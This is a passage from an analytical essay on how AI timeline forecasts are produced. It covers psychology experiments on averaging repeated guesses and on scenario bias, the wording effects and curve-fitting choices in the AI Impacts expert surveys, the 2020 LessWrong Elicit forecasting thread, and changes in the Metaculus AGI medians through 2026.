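|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vul and Pashler | immediate | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 |
| Vul and Pashler | three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 |
| Steegen and colleagues | immediate | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 |
| Steegen and colleagues | three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 |

In all four groups, the average of the two guesses was more accurate than either guess, and the second guess was less accurate than the first. So thinking again helped only if people averaged the new answer with the old one instead of replacing it. However, the instruction to give a different number may have pushed some people away from a good first guess.

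The evidence on waiting is less clear. In the original experiment, the average of the two guesses had a squared error 18 per cent lower than the first guess when people waited three weeks between guesses, and 8 per cent lower when they didn't wait. In Leuven the reductions were 10 and 8 per cent, which was not a significant difference. Waiting did help there when the average was compared with the second guess instead of the first.

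A much larger set of guesses comes from a Dutch casino chain, which offered €100,000 in each of three years to whoever came closest to guessing the number of objects in a champagne glass. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) analysed almost 1.2 million entries. The average of a person's first two guesses was again more accurate than either guess alone. Averaging reduced the error by 16 to 18 per cent when the person had entered both guesses at once, and by about 30 per cent when more than five weeks had passed between them. People chose when to enter, so the delay may not explain all of the difference.

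Unlike the students, the casino's visitors also got better from one guess to the next. They could talk to each other and come back to look at the glass again, so some of this improvement may have come from new information.

Van Dolder and van den Assem calculated that averaging an unlimited number of one person's guesses would do only about as well as averaging one guess each from two people. Averaging cancels a person's random noise, but it can't remove a bias shared by all of that person's guesses, and in this contest the biases varied about twice as much as the noise. The choice of average also mattered, as it did for the survey answers about full automation. The ordinary mean of all the guesses was more than four times the true number in every year, while the geometric mean was never off by more than 86 per cent.

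### Looking for reasons to be wrong

People may be able to counter a bias that survives repetition by arguing against themselves. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff tested this in *Reasons for Confidence* (1980). Participants chose between two answers to general knowledge questions and said how sure they were. People are usually too sure on such questions. Writing down reasons for and against the chosen answer brought participants' confidence closer to their accuracy, and a follow-up experiment found that only the reasons against helped.

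Herzog and Hertwig (2009), in *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind*, tested whether a similar exercise also produces better estimates. They asked 101 students in Basel to date 40 historical events from the 16th to the 19th century. Half then simply guessed again. The rest had to assume that their first date was wrong, think of reasons why, decide whether it was too early or too late, and give a second date.

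The exercise can work even if the second guess is worse than the first, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel. If the truth is 100 and someone guesses 110 and then 80, the average is 95, which is closer than either guess. Averaging improves on the first guess when the second falls on the other side of the truth and is less than three times as far off. If both guesses fall on the same side, averaging helps only if the second is more accurate.

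By the researchers' measure, averaging the two dates improved accuracy by 4.1 percentage points for the students who had argued against themselves, and by 0.3 points for those who had just guessed again. Averaging with the guess of another student chosen at random would have improved it by 7.1 points.

A reanalysis of the data by White and Antonakis, *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments*, weakened this result. Students without special instructions had repeated their first date about 20 per cent of the time, against less than 1 per cent in the other group. Each repeated date counted as zero improvement, which lowered that group's score on the measure Herzog and Hertwig had used. When White and Antonakis compared each student's typical error before and after averaging, both groups had improved by 5.1 years. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*,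 Herzog and Hertwig (2013) defended their measure, arguing that reluctance to change one's answer is a real psychological fact, but they agreed that the advantage of their method depends on how one measures accuracy.

Later research casts doubt on one step in Herzog and Hertwig's instructions, which asked people to decide whether their first guess was too high or too low. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 participants, in which the benefit of averaging the two guesses depended on whether people made this decision explicitly. Making it explicitly can cancel the benefit, according to Chicago Booth's *The Hazards of Second-Guessing*. Listing reasons against an answer therefore has better support as a way to reduce overconfidence than as a way to improve an estimate.

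### Scenarios and plans

People who study AI timelines tend to break the future into possible paths and imagine each in detail, rather than just guess twice, and this can bias their forecasts. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked students for the probability that a randomly chosen death in the United States had a natural cause. The average answer was 58 per cent. Other students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73 per cent. For unnatural causes, the figure rose from 32 to 53 per cent when students judged accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes separately.

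Splitting the event improved the estimate for natural causes but worsened the one for unnatural causes, since well under a tenth of deaths were unnatural. The two totals also added up to 126 per cent, which is impossible. Describing the parts of an event reminds people of possibilities they overlook when they consider it as a whole, but they don't lower their other probabilities to compensate.

Philip Tetlock found the same pattern among professionals. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he described exercises in which specialists imagined in detail how a country's future might unfold, including the break-up of Canada. The more finely they divided the possibilities, the higher the probabilities they assigned, until the total exceeded 100 per cent. The open-minded experts, who otherwise forecast better, were more prone to this than those who interpreted everything using one big idea. A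 forecaster who writes out five routes to TAI should therefore also write out the ways it could fail to arrive, and check that the probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

Detailed planning has a related effect. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students in 1994 when they would finish their theses. The students predicted about 34 days on average and took about 56. Even their predictions for the case where everything went as badly as possible averaged about 49 days. In a later study by Buehler and Griffin, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish earlier than other people expected to, but they didn't finish earlier.

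However, Justin Kruger and Matt Evans found in 2004 that people gave longer estimates after listing the separate steps in a task, so detail doesn't always lead to optimism. Its effect seems to depend on whether someone imagines the work going to plan or counts everything that has to be done. Buehler and his colleagues also found that people underestimated how long they themselves would take but not how long others would. If this carries over to AI, the head of an AI company is more likely than an outside forecaster to underestimate how long the company's work will take.

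### From trivia to forecasts decades ahead

Most of these experiments took minutes and used questions whose answers the researchers could look up but participants mostly could not. Steegen and colleagues excluded people who admitted looking up answers. The experiments are therefore good tests of reflection alone, but this limits what they can show about someone like Snodin, who spent much of his time reading other people's forecasts. None compares a gut estimate with one made after a week's research.

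The findings about noise probably carry over best to AI timelines. If a forecaster's number depends on which arguments are on their mind that day, they can write down a probability for the same claim several times, weeks apart, and average the answers. This takes little effort, and the casino data suggest a modest gain in accuracy. The gain for TAI could well be smaller, because the serious disagreements are about questions such as whether AGI would speed up economic growth, and a forecaster who is wrong about that will be wrong in every guess.

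Asking other people improved estimates more than guessing again, both in Basel and at the casino, but this depended on their making different mistakes. AI forecasters read each other's work, so their errors are probably more alike than those of strangers guessing the contents of a champagne glass. The effect of splitting events into scenarios is easier to extend to AI, since Tetlock found it in experts judging real political futures. But it only shows that the experts' probabilities were inconsistent, and a forecaster whose probabilities add up to 100% can still be wrong by decades.

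## Surveys of AI researchers: how the question changes the year

Most published figures for what AI researchers expect come from people who spent minutes on their answers, whereas Snodin spent forty hours. AI Impacts surveyed researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and its methods *FAQ* puts the time needed at about 15 minutes. Nobody can build a model in that time, so most answers must be gut estimates. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in the *FAQ* that readers should treat the forecasts as rough estimates.

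The surveys have one major advantage over a single forecaster's account. AI Impacts randomly assigns respondents to different wordings of almost the same question, so any large difference between the groups comes from the wording, not the respondents.

### Naming the probability or naming the year

A survey can ask for a forecast in two ways. A **fixed-probability question** gives a probability, such as 50 per cent, and asks for the year by which arrival is that likely. A **fixed-year question** gives a year, or a number of years from now, and asks for the probability of arrival by then. If respondents had already settled on a probability for every year, the form of the question wouldn't affect the forecast.

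Müller and Bostrom used only the fixed-probability form in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016). In 2012 and 2013 they asked 170 people for the years by which they saw a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), in the weaker sense of a machine that can do most human professions. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick "never". The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075.

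Since 2016, AI Impacts has used both forms. Half the respondents say how many years it will take for the probability of arrival to reach 10, 50 and 90 per cent. The other half give the probability of arrival within three set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Each person gets the same form throughout the questionnaire, to avoid confusion.

Adamczewski published the raw answers from 2023, before any curve fitting. These are the medians:

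| Question | HLMI | Full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (full automation) | 50% | 10% |

People asked how many years it would take for the chance of HLMI to reach 50 per cent typically said 20. But people asked for the chance of HLMI within 20 years typically said 30 per cent, and their median answer reached 50 per cent only at 40 years. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, fitted curves to the answers and found the same two-to-one ratio. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away for the group given fixed probabilities and 34 years away for the group given fixed years.

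The effect appears in forecasts about retail salespeople as well as HLMI. Of the respondents who gave a year for a 50 per cent chance that machines could replace retail salespeople, 85 per cent named 2043 or earlier, but those who gave a probability for 2043 had a median of 50 per cent. AI Impacts' *Chance date bias* reports that in 2016 the fixed-year form produced later forecasts from both AI researchers and workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The cause therefore can't be peculiar to AI experts.

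*Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang et al., 2022) describes a similar survey that another group ran in 2019, of 296 people who had presented at two leading machine learning conferences. The fixed-probability form reportedly gave timelines 57 per cent shorter than the fixed-year form, a slightly larger reduction than the halving in 2023.

Nobody has shown which form of the question gives more accurate AI forecasts. AI Impacts says that it doesn't know, and that it hasn't seen the bias elsewhere. Researchers can't yet compare the two kinds of answer with the outcome, because HLMI doesn't exist yet. The surveys' forecasts of smaller milestones are a more promising test, because some of them can already be checked.

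One practical advantage of the fixed-year form is that someone who thinks the event will probably never happen can give a low probability for every year. A fixed-probability question requires the same person to name a date they don't believe in, unless it includes a "never" box like Müller and Bostrom's.

AI Impacts deals with the problem by combining the two groups. Its 2023 headline forecast for HLMI was a 50 per cent chance by 2047. That year would have been about 2040 if everyone had answered the fixed-probability form, and about 2057 if everyone had answered the fixed-year form. The 2047 figure therefore reflects the decision to use each form for half of the sample, as well as the opinions of AI researchers.

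### Tasks and occupations

Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" changes the year even more. The 2,778 researchers who took part in 2023 gave HLMI, which is defined in terms of tasks, a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and 50 per cent by 2047. They gave full automation of labour, which is defined in terms of occupations, a 10 per cent chance by 2037 and 50 per cent by 2116. The 50 per cent dates are 69 years apart, even though full automation should arrive with HLMI or soon after.

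Grace and colleagues call the gap surprising and say they don't know the reason. They mention several differences between the questions that could have contributed.

One difference is that only the HLMI question assumed that science continues "without major negative disruption". A respondent who feared a war or a global collapse would have to account for it when forecasting full automation but not when forecasting HLMI. This can explain only a small part of the gap. If someone gave such a disaster a 50 per cent chance and thought it would prevent automation for good, their probability of full automation would be half their probability of HLMI. It would therefore reach 10 per cent when the HLMI figure reached 20 per cent, which the medians above place between 5 and 20 years from the survey. The median answer for a 10 per cent chance of full automation was 40 years.

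The order of the questions is a more likely cause. Before forecasting full automation, respondents estimated when machines would be able to replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, and gave a date for that too. This meant they had a difficult case in mind when they reached the main question, which the HLMI respondents did not. Kruger and Evans similarly found that people gave longer estimates for everyday plans after listing the steps. However, the survey can't show how much the order mattered, because everyone who was asked about full automation answered the questions about occupations first. AI Impacts could find out by asking some respondents about full automation without those questions.

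Respondents may also have pictured different things. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Impacts Survey*, stresses that the HLMI definition is demanding because it covers all tasks, not just intellectual ones. But someone skimming could easily see "machine intelligence" and think of desk work, while "occupation" may suggest a person whom customers trust and the law holds responsible. Both questions included instructions to ignore jobs where being human is an advantage in itself and to consider feasibility, not adoption, but we don't know how many respondents took this in.

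In the same survey, Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they began working in it. If progress continued at the same average speed, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. That is much closer to the direct forecast of 24 years for HLMI than to the 93 years for full automation. It is a weak reason to take the HLMI date more seriously, because the calculation ignores any acceleration and concerns areas of AI research rather than jobs such as surgery.

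On this evidence, most of the gap is probably due to the difference between the questions. If so, researchers lack a firm opinion about when machines will be able to do all human work. They react differently to a question about tasks than to one about jobs, and few have had any reason to reconcile the two reactions.

### From three answers to a headline

Nobody in these surveys draws a curve. Each respondent types three numbers, and the researchers turn thousands of these sets into a single year.

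They start by fitting a curve to each person's three points. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves for quantities that can't be negative, such as waiting times. Two parameters control its shape and its scale. For each respondent, a computer looks for the parameters that make the sum

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

as small as possible, where p₁ is the probability the person attached to time t₁, and F(t₁) is the curve's probability for the same time. Once every respondent has a full curve, the two forms of the question no longer matter for the calculation. The researchers take the plain average of everyone's probabilities for each year, which gives a combined curve, and the headline is the year in which the combined curve reaches 50 per cent.

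Suppose Ana and Carla answer fixed-probability questions. Ana puts the 10 per cent chance at 2 years, the 50 per cent chance at 10 and the 90 per cent chance at 30, while Carla puts them at 15, 100 and 300 years. Bo answers fixed-year questions and gives a 30 per cent chance within 10 years, 50 per cent within 20 and 75 per cent within 40.

To keep the arithmetic easy, the example uses the simplest curve in the gamma family,

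F(t) = 1 − 0.5^(t/m),

where m is the number of years until an even chance. With m set to 10 for Ana, 20 for Bo and 100 for Carla, the curves come within three percentage points of all nine answers.

| Years from now | Ana | Bo | Carla | Average | Middle value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 29% | 7% | 29% | 29% |
| 20 | 75% | 50% | 13% | 46% | 50% |
| 23 | 80% | 55% | 15% | 50% | 55% |
| 50 | 97% | 82% | 29% | 69% | 82% |
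| 100 | 99.9% | 97% | 50% | 82% | 97% |

The average of the three people's forecasts reaches 50 per cent after about 23 years, so a survey taken in 2023 would report 2046, a year none of them gave.

The researchers average probabilities rather than years because a few extreme dates can distort an average of years, as they did with the raw answers about full automation. If Carla had said 1,000 years instead of 100, the average of the three respondents' median years would rise from about 43 years to 343, while the headline figure from the combined curve would rise only from 23 years to 28. In Müller and Bostrom's survey, the mean answer for a 50 per cent chance was 2081, while the median was 2040.

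Another option is to take the middle probability for each year instead of the average. In the example the middle person is always Bo, so the headline figure becomes 20 years, whatever Carla says. The later part of the curve changes more: the middle value reaches 80 per cent in 46 years, while the average takes 87 because Carla's low probabilities pull it down.

Fitting a curve also supplies answers that respondents never gave. The fixed-year questions about full automation stopped at 50 years, and the median probability for that date was 10 per cent. A respondent who gave that answer did not say when their probability would reach 50 per cent. The fitted curve extends far beyond the 50-year limit to produce that date, which is then used to calculate the headline estimate of 2116.

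### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski went back to the 2023 answers and tried different choices at each of these stages.

The choice of curve mattered least, even though some of the original fits were bad. A gamma curve has two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's answers, and the fitting method sometimes matches two at the expense of the third. One respondent gave the event a 90 per cent chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve made it 99.98 per cent. Adamczewski judged more than 15 per cent of the fits to be extremely poor. But the combined result hardly changed when he replaced the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points, or when he kept the gamma curves and used a fitting rule that gives more weight to errors near 0 and 100 per cent.

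Combining people's curves by the median instead of the average, as in the last column of the example, changed the dates a lot. For every milestone he examined, the median gave later dates than the average at the low end of the curve and earlier dates at the high end. This is expected when a minority disagrees strongly with the rest, because the median doesn't depend on how extreme the minority's answers are. A few people who are almost sure of automation raise the average probability for the next couple of decades, and a few who think it almost impossible lower the average for the distant future.

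Whether the median should ignore extreme answers is a matter of judgement, because doing so discards knowledge if the answers come from people who know something, but removes noise if they come from people who typed a number carelessly. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low", and says he chose it because it gives the same result whether one combines probabilities or years. He also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which Snodin came to prefer, but couldn't use it because many respondents gave a probability of exactly 0 or 100 per cent, and a single such answer can determine the combined figure.

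His other major change was to merge the questions about tasks and occupations, giving them equal weight. He regards them as two versions of one question, and he thinks publishing two results lets readers choose whichever suits them. To see which dates readers use, he looked at 20 works that cite the 2023 survey. Seven reported at least one of the two dates. Six of those gave only the date for tasks, and one also gave the much later date for occupations.

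These are the curves he compared:

| Event and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks (HLMI), gamma curves, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations (full automation), gamma curves, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The occupations row reaches 50 per cent in 2110, rather than 2116 as in the original paper, because of small differences in the calculation. The end of an averaged curve can mean little. Here, the date for 80 per cent, 2843, depends on people who think automation is very unlikely and on how a formula extends their answers by hundreds of years.

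Adamczewski's own curve reaches 50 per cent in 2073, 26 years later than the headline year that most citing works repeated. Instead of that single year, he prefers to publish a range, from a 20 per cent chance by 2048 to an 80 per cent chance by 2103. For a shorter summary, he suggests saying that experts think full automation is most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103.

The shortest version is easy to misread because it leaves out a 20 per cent chance of arrival before 2048, which may be the most important part of the forecast for someone preparing for advanced AI. The 2048 date also depends heavily on Adamczewski's choices. Using only the forecasts for tasks, averaged in the original way, moves the 20 per cent point to 2031, 17 years earlier.

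Merging the questions also has a drawback, because the merged curve forecasts neither event if respondents understood tasks and occupations as different events. If the two really are the same event, merging averages out an effect of wording, as AI Impacts does with its fixed-year and fixed-probability groups. Adamczewski accepts that someone strict might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable", since the answers vary so much with the wording. He merges them anyway because he thinks people need a usable summary, and a single headline will spread whether or not the researchers choose it.

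### The headline from 2016 to 2024

The strongest reason to keep using these questions, despite their problems, is that AI Impacts has asked them in almost the same words each time. A constant bias affects the level of the answers much more than the direction in which they change between surveys.

The table combines figures from Grace and colleagues with Portfolio's figures for the latest survey. All the dates are for a 50 per cent chance.

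| Survey | Respondents | HLMI | Years away | Full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 37 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 56 |

Some accounts give 2059 for the 2022 survey, which is the figure in a preliminary report, *2022 AI Expert Survey Results*. The later paper gives 2060.

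The forecast date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022. The number of years remaining fell by eight, but six of those years had already passed. The date then moved 13 years earlier in about 15 months. The forecast date for full automation instead moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier by 2023.

The survey's methods don't seem to explain the large change in 2023. AI Impacts invited authors from six publication venues instead of two, but respondents from the new venues gave similar answers to those from the old ones. The two forms of the question can't explain the change either. The fixed-year group, whose timelines are always longer, put HLMI 34 years away in 2023, sooner than the 37 years that both groups combined gave in 2022. Grace and colleagues also compared only people who had answered the fixed-probability questions, and found that the difference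 was very unlikely to be due to chance for either event. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys and is an obvious candidate for the cause, although the surveys can't prove that it changed researchers' minds.

Forecasts for smaller milestones changed much less. The 2022 and 2023 surveys shared 32 questions about specific tasks, such as folding laundry or writing a best-selling novel. On average, the 50 per cent dates for these moved one year earlier. Most of the tasks were already expected within ten years, so their dates could not move as far, but the change was still proportionally smaller than HLMI's drop from 37 years to 24.

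Between 2016 and 2023, the forecast dates for 15 of the 18 repeated tasks moved later, while the date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier. Some of the task delays were inevitable, because if respondents in 2016 expected a machine to manage a task by about 2020, anyone in 2023 who thought it still couldn't had to give a later date. Even so, researchers who based their HLMI forecast on the individual abilities it requires would have struggled to justify an earlier date for HLMI when most of those abilities had moved later. The pattern fits better with people answering the HLMI question from a general impression of how fast the field is moving.

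AI Impacts carried out its latest survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were about 21 months old when they appeared, so the HLMI date of 2042 reflects what researchers thought at the end of 2024.

It is also less clear than before whose opinion the figure represents. Of the people AI Impacts contacted, 21 per cent took part in 2016 and 15 per cent in 2023. For 2024, Portfolio reports replies from about 10 per cent of 19,874 addresses. To avoid overrepresenting people with strong opinions, AI Impacts pays respondents, and its 2023 invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress. It also checks who doesn't reply. In 2023, people with a first degree from Asia were less likely than average to take part, and they expected HLMI sooner, so a balanced sample would have given a somewhat earlier date.

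Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because their employers publish less and less at the conferences where AI Impacts collects names. If they expect HLMI as early as some heads of those companies do, their absence also makes the headline forecast too late. Older surveys may have had the opposite problem. Walsh's *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of Müller and Bostrom's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, chosen from the 100 most cited authors in the field. Walsh suspected that AGI specialists tended to expect HLMI early. In that survey, the median year for a 50 per cent chance of HLMI was 2040 in the AGI group and 2050 among the most cited authors.

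Putting Müller and Bostrom's 2040 at the start of the series would be a mistake. The 2013 and 2016 surveys covered different groups of people and events of different difficulty. Müller and Bostrom used only the form of question that gives earlier dates, and their 2040 is a median of individual years, while the 2061 figure comes from averaged curves. Any of these differences could move the headline date by years without anyone changing their mind, so the 21-year gap doesn't show that researchers became more pessimistic between the surveys.

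### Asking the same people again

AI Impacts surveys a new sample of researchers each time, so its results can't show whether any individual changed their forecast. The headline forecast would also become earlier if nobody changed their mind but younger researchers with shorter timelines replaced older ones.

In 2019, Zhang and colleagues surveyed a new sample and also went back to people who had taken part in 2016, which they believe nobody had done before for AI forecasts. Reportedly, only 49 people answered again. In 2016 their combined forecast had put a 50 per cent chance of HLMI at 2062, close to the full sample's 2061. By 2019 that date had moved to 2076. Researchers contacted for the first time in 2019 gave 2060, so the date from new samples had hardly changed.

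The 14-year delay among the returning respondents was not statistically significant, and by a rough calculation, three or four people could have caused it. In the 2023 survey, the combined curve for HLMI took 63 years to climb from 50 to 80 per cent, or about half a percentage point a year. On a curve that flat, lowering the probabilities by 7 points delays the 50 per cent date by about 14 years. Each of the 49 respondents can move the average by about 2 points, so three or four of them could lower it by 7 points by going from near certainty to near zero.

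Some delay would also be consistent with good reasoning. Three years had passed without HLMI, so a forecaster who assumed constant yearly odds would have moved the date later by three of the 14 years.

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) notes that Zhang and colleagues reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, which makes much of their data hard to compare with the rest of the series. The new samples' forecasts of 2061 and 2060 could therefore be close only because the new wording happened to offset a real change in opinion.

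The returning respondents also answered three years before ChatGPT, so their answers don't cover the fall after 2022. Many individuals probably did shorten their timelines, because the fall was large, appeared in answers to both forms of the question, and happened too quickly for a new generation of researchers to explain much of it. AI Impacts would have to ask the same people the same questions again to find out how many people's timelines shortened, and by how much.

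## Metaculus and the 2020 LessWrong thread: drawing a whole distribution

AI Impacts takes three points from each researcher and uses a formula to draw the rest of the curve. In August 2020, the organisers of a LessWrong thread asked people to draw the whole curve themselves and post it where others could criticise it. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, has collected full curves for AGI since 2020. Even a fully drawn curve depends on the drawing tool and the wording of the question.

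### Fourteen curves from LessWrong

The organisers thought people might forecast better if they could see and compare each other's timelines. Participants used Elicit, a tool the research organisation Ought was developing. They chose ranges of dates and typed a probability for each, and Elicit turned these into a curve from 2021 to 2100. A single category covered everything after 2100, including "never".

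Fourteen people posted forecasts. *Reflections on AI Timelines Forecasting Thread*, a summary by one of the organisers, gives the pooled curve a median of June 2047 and a most likely date of November 2033. The earliest individual median was June 2030 and the latest was after 2100. The organisers weighted each forecast by the votes its comment received, so forecasts that readers liked count for more in the pooled curve, though they weren't necessarily the most accurate.

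Some of the spread came from people forecasting different events, because the thread asked about "human-level AGI" without defining it. Rohin Shah forecast TAI instead. Tim Dettmers, who worked on large language models, required a system that makes no "silly" mistakes. He thought ordinary computers would never achieve this, and that if quantum computers didn't by about 2037, nothing would. Under a looser standard, he would roughly agree with Ethan Perez, another participant, who thought scaling up existing methods might be enough. The organisers found the question's vagueness useful for bringing out such differences, but it was also why they shared the pooled dates "mostly for curiosity's sake".

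### Why the median came 13 years after the likeliest date

Many participants combined a scenario in which current methods soon lead to AGI with one in which AGI needs breakthroughs that could come at almost any time. The first scenario produces a tall, narrow peak in the curve, and the second produces a long, low tail. The most likely date falls in the peak, even if the peak contains much less than half of the probability.

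Perez's forecast shows how this works. He gave a 25 per cent chance that existing methods would produce AGI between 2024 and 2037. He meant to spread another 60 per cent evenly over the years to 2100, and left 15 per cent for later or never. Each year in the early window is then more than three times as likely as any year after it. But by the end of 2037 the total is only

25% + 17 × (60% / 79) ≈ 38%,

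because 17 of the 79 years have passed. At about 0.76 points a year, the curve takes another 16 years to reach 50 per cent, in about 2053.

A participant called datscilly relied partly on a rule of thumb that gives an even bigger gap. The rule gives an even chance that something will last at least as long again as it already has. AI research began with a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, 64 years before the thread, so the probability of AGI within t years is

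F(t) = t / (64 + t).

This curve reaches 50 per cent after 64 years, in 2084. It rises fastest at the start, so the most likely year is always the current one. One commenter objected that we know enough about the present state of AI to rule out such high odds for the next few months or years.

Pooling also tends to make the most likely date early, because people who expect AGI soon tend to concentrate their probability in a few years, while people who expect it later spread theirs over decades. The pooled curve gave only about a 30 per cent chance of AGI by 2036, more than two years after the curve's most likely date.

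### What made people revise

Two participants, Perez and Ben Pace, revised their forecasts in the thread, though the organisers heard of several others who changed their minds elsewhere. Pace had given a 30 per cent chance that the world would reach a stable state in which nobody could build AGI alone, which would delay it for as long as safety work required. Another user called this wildly optimistic. Pace agreed, and his new forecast gave a combined 15 per cent to that outcome and the collapse of civilisation. Perez raised his probability for "after 2100 or never" from 5 to 15 per cent after comments from the researcher Adam Gleave.

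In both cases the criticism was about a particular part of the curve. The organisers thought Elicit helped because it usually tied each probability to a stated assumption, which made surprising numbers easy to find. If Pace had posted only a median year, readers could not have seen the 30 per cent.

Whole curves also let people find the dates on which they disagree most. When one participant gave AGI by 2030 a 39 per cent chance and another gave it 5 per cent, a third person proposed a bet at the average, 22 per cent. The first participant would win $78 if AGI came by 2030 and lose $22 otherwise, so each side would expect to gain $17 by their own estimate. The first participant replied that he would have little use for the money if he won.

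Perez's median moved again, from 2046 to 2040, when someone blended his curve with datscilly's. The blend kept his 25 per cent for existing methods and his 15 per cent for "after 2100 or never". It replaced his even spread of the other 60 per cent with datscilly's forecast, rescaled to end in 2100.

Perez then noticed that Elicit's smoothing had made the tail of his original curve slope down towards 2100, when he wanted it flat. The calculation above gives his intended curve a median of about 2053, so the smoothing seems to have made his median about seven years earlier. Compared with the curve he intended, the blend moved the median by about 13 years rather than six.

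He said the blend represented his beliefs better, but worried that it counted some routes to AGI twice. Datscilly's rule makes no assumption about how AGI arrives, so it already covers the chance that existing methods will be enough. Adding Perez's separate 25 per cent for that route would make the forecast too early.

Other people made mistakes when entering their curves. Pace accidentally put some of his probability in 2080–2100 instead of after 2100. Dettmers thought AGI might never come, but he put nothing after 2037 until a friend told him to put the probability of "never" after 2100. A drawn curve, like a fitted one, therefore needs checking against what its author believes.

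Participants who returned to the thread later had changed their minds for more varied reasons. One moved their median from 2079 to about 2060 after settling on a definition and deciding that very large investment in AI was plausible. Shah moved his median to about 2045, still later than the 2040 or so he had given in 2019.

Mati Roy gave a 21 per cent chance of AGI by 2100, defining AGI as an AI better at any task than any human alive in 2020. When he replaced "task" with "game", that milestone felt much closer to him. Since a game is just a task with clear rules, he concluded that he had been doubting people's ability to specify what they want, not AI's ability. He later gave AGI a 72 per cent chance by 2070, but a long conversation about scaling in 2022 also shortened his timeline, so we can't attribute the whole change to the new wording.

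### What Metaculus asks

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus by using sliders to shape a curve. The site combines everyone's curves into a "community prediction" and publishes its median and quartiles (the dates by which the combined curve reaches 25 and 75 per cent). Forecasters can revise as often as they like. They earn points, but the main AGI questions can stay open until about 2200, so the points may be a weak incentive.

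The easier of its two main questions is about "weakly general AI", though it originally used the term AGI. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to pass four tests:

- a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, a contest for conversational programs
- a score of at least 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to
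- a score at the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, using images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data
- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its answers. If people disagree about whether it qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

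The question about the "first general AI system" has harder requirements. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*, the system must, among other things, pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges send text, images and audio and try hard to expose the machine. It must also be able to control a robot that assembles a model Ferrari from written instructions, and average at least 90 per cent on a set of exam questions from many fields.

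### The crowd's medians since 2020

The Metaculus median for weakly general AI fell from 2050 in early 2020 to October 2042, and then to January 2026 about a year later, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* puts the median at 2028 on 31 October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, so it can't explain the fall to 2028.

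Saved copies of the site give these later medians:

| Date of copy | Weakly general AI | First general AI |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | – | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | – |
| February 2026 | – | April 2033 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
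| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

On Metaculus' harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, the median forecast moved 21 months earlier between December 2024 and February 2025. By August it had moved back to July 2032, so the shift seen in February did not last.

The median date for the easier question became 16 months later over the 11 months to July 2026. With constant yearly odds, the passage of time alone would have made it 11 months later. It then became almost a year earlier in three months, and the harder question's median date became almost two years earlier.

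Between the June and October snapshots of the Metaculus forecast, the date by which the crowd saw a 25 per cent chance of a first general AI system moved one year earlier, from March 2029 to March 2028. The 75 per cent date moved almost five years earlier, from June 2041 to October 2036. Most of the change was therefore in the late part of the curve, as forecasters gave less probability to a long wait.

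### Evidence, participants or wording

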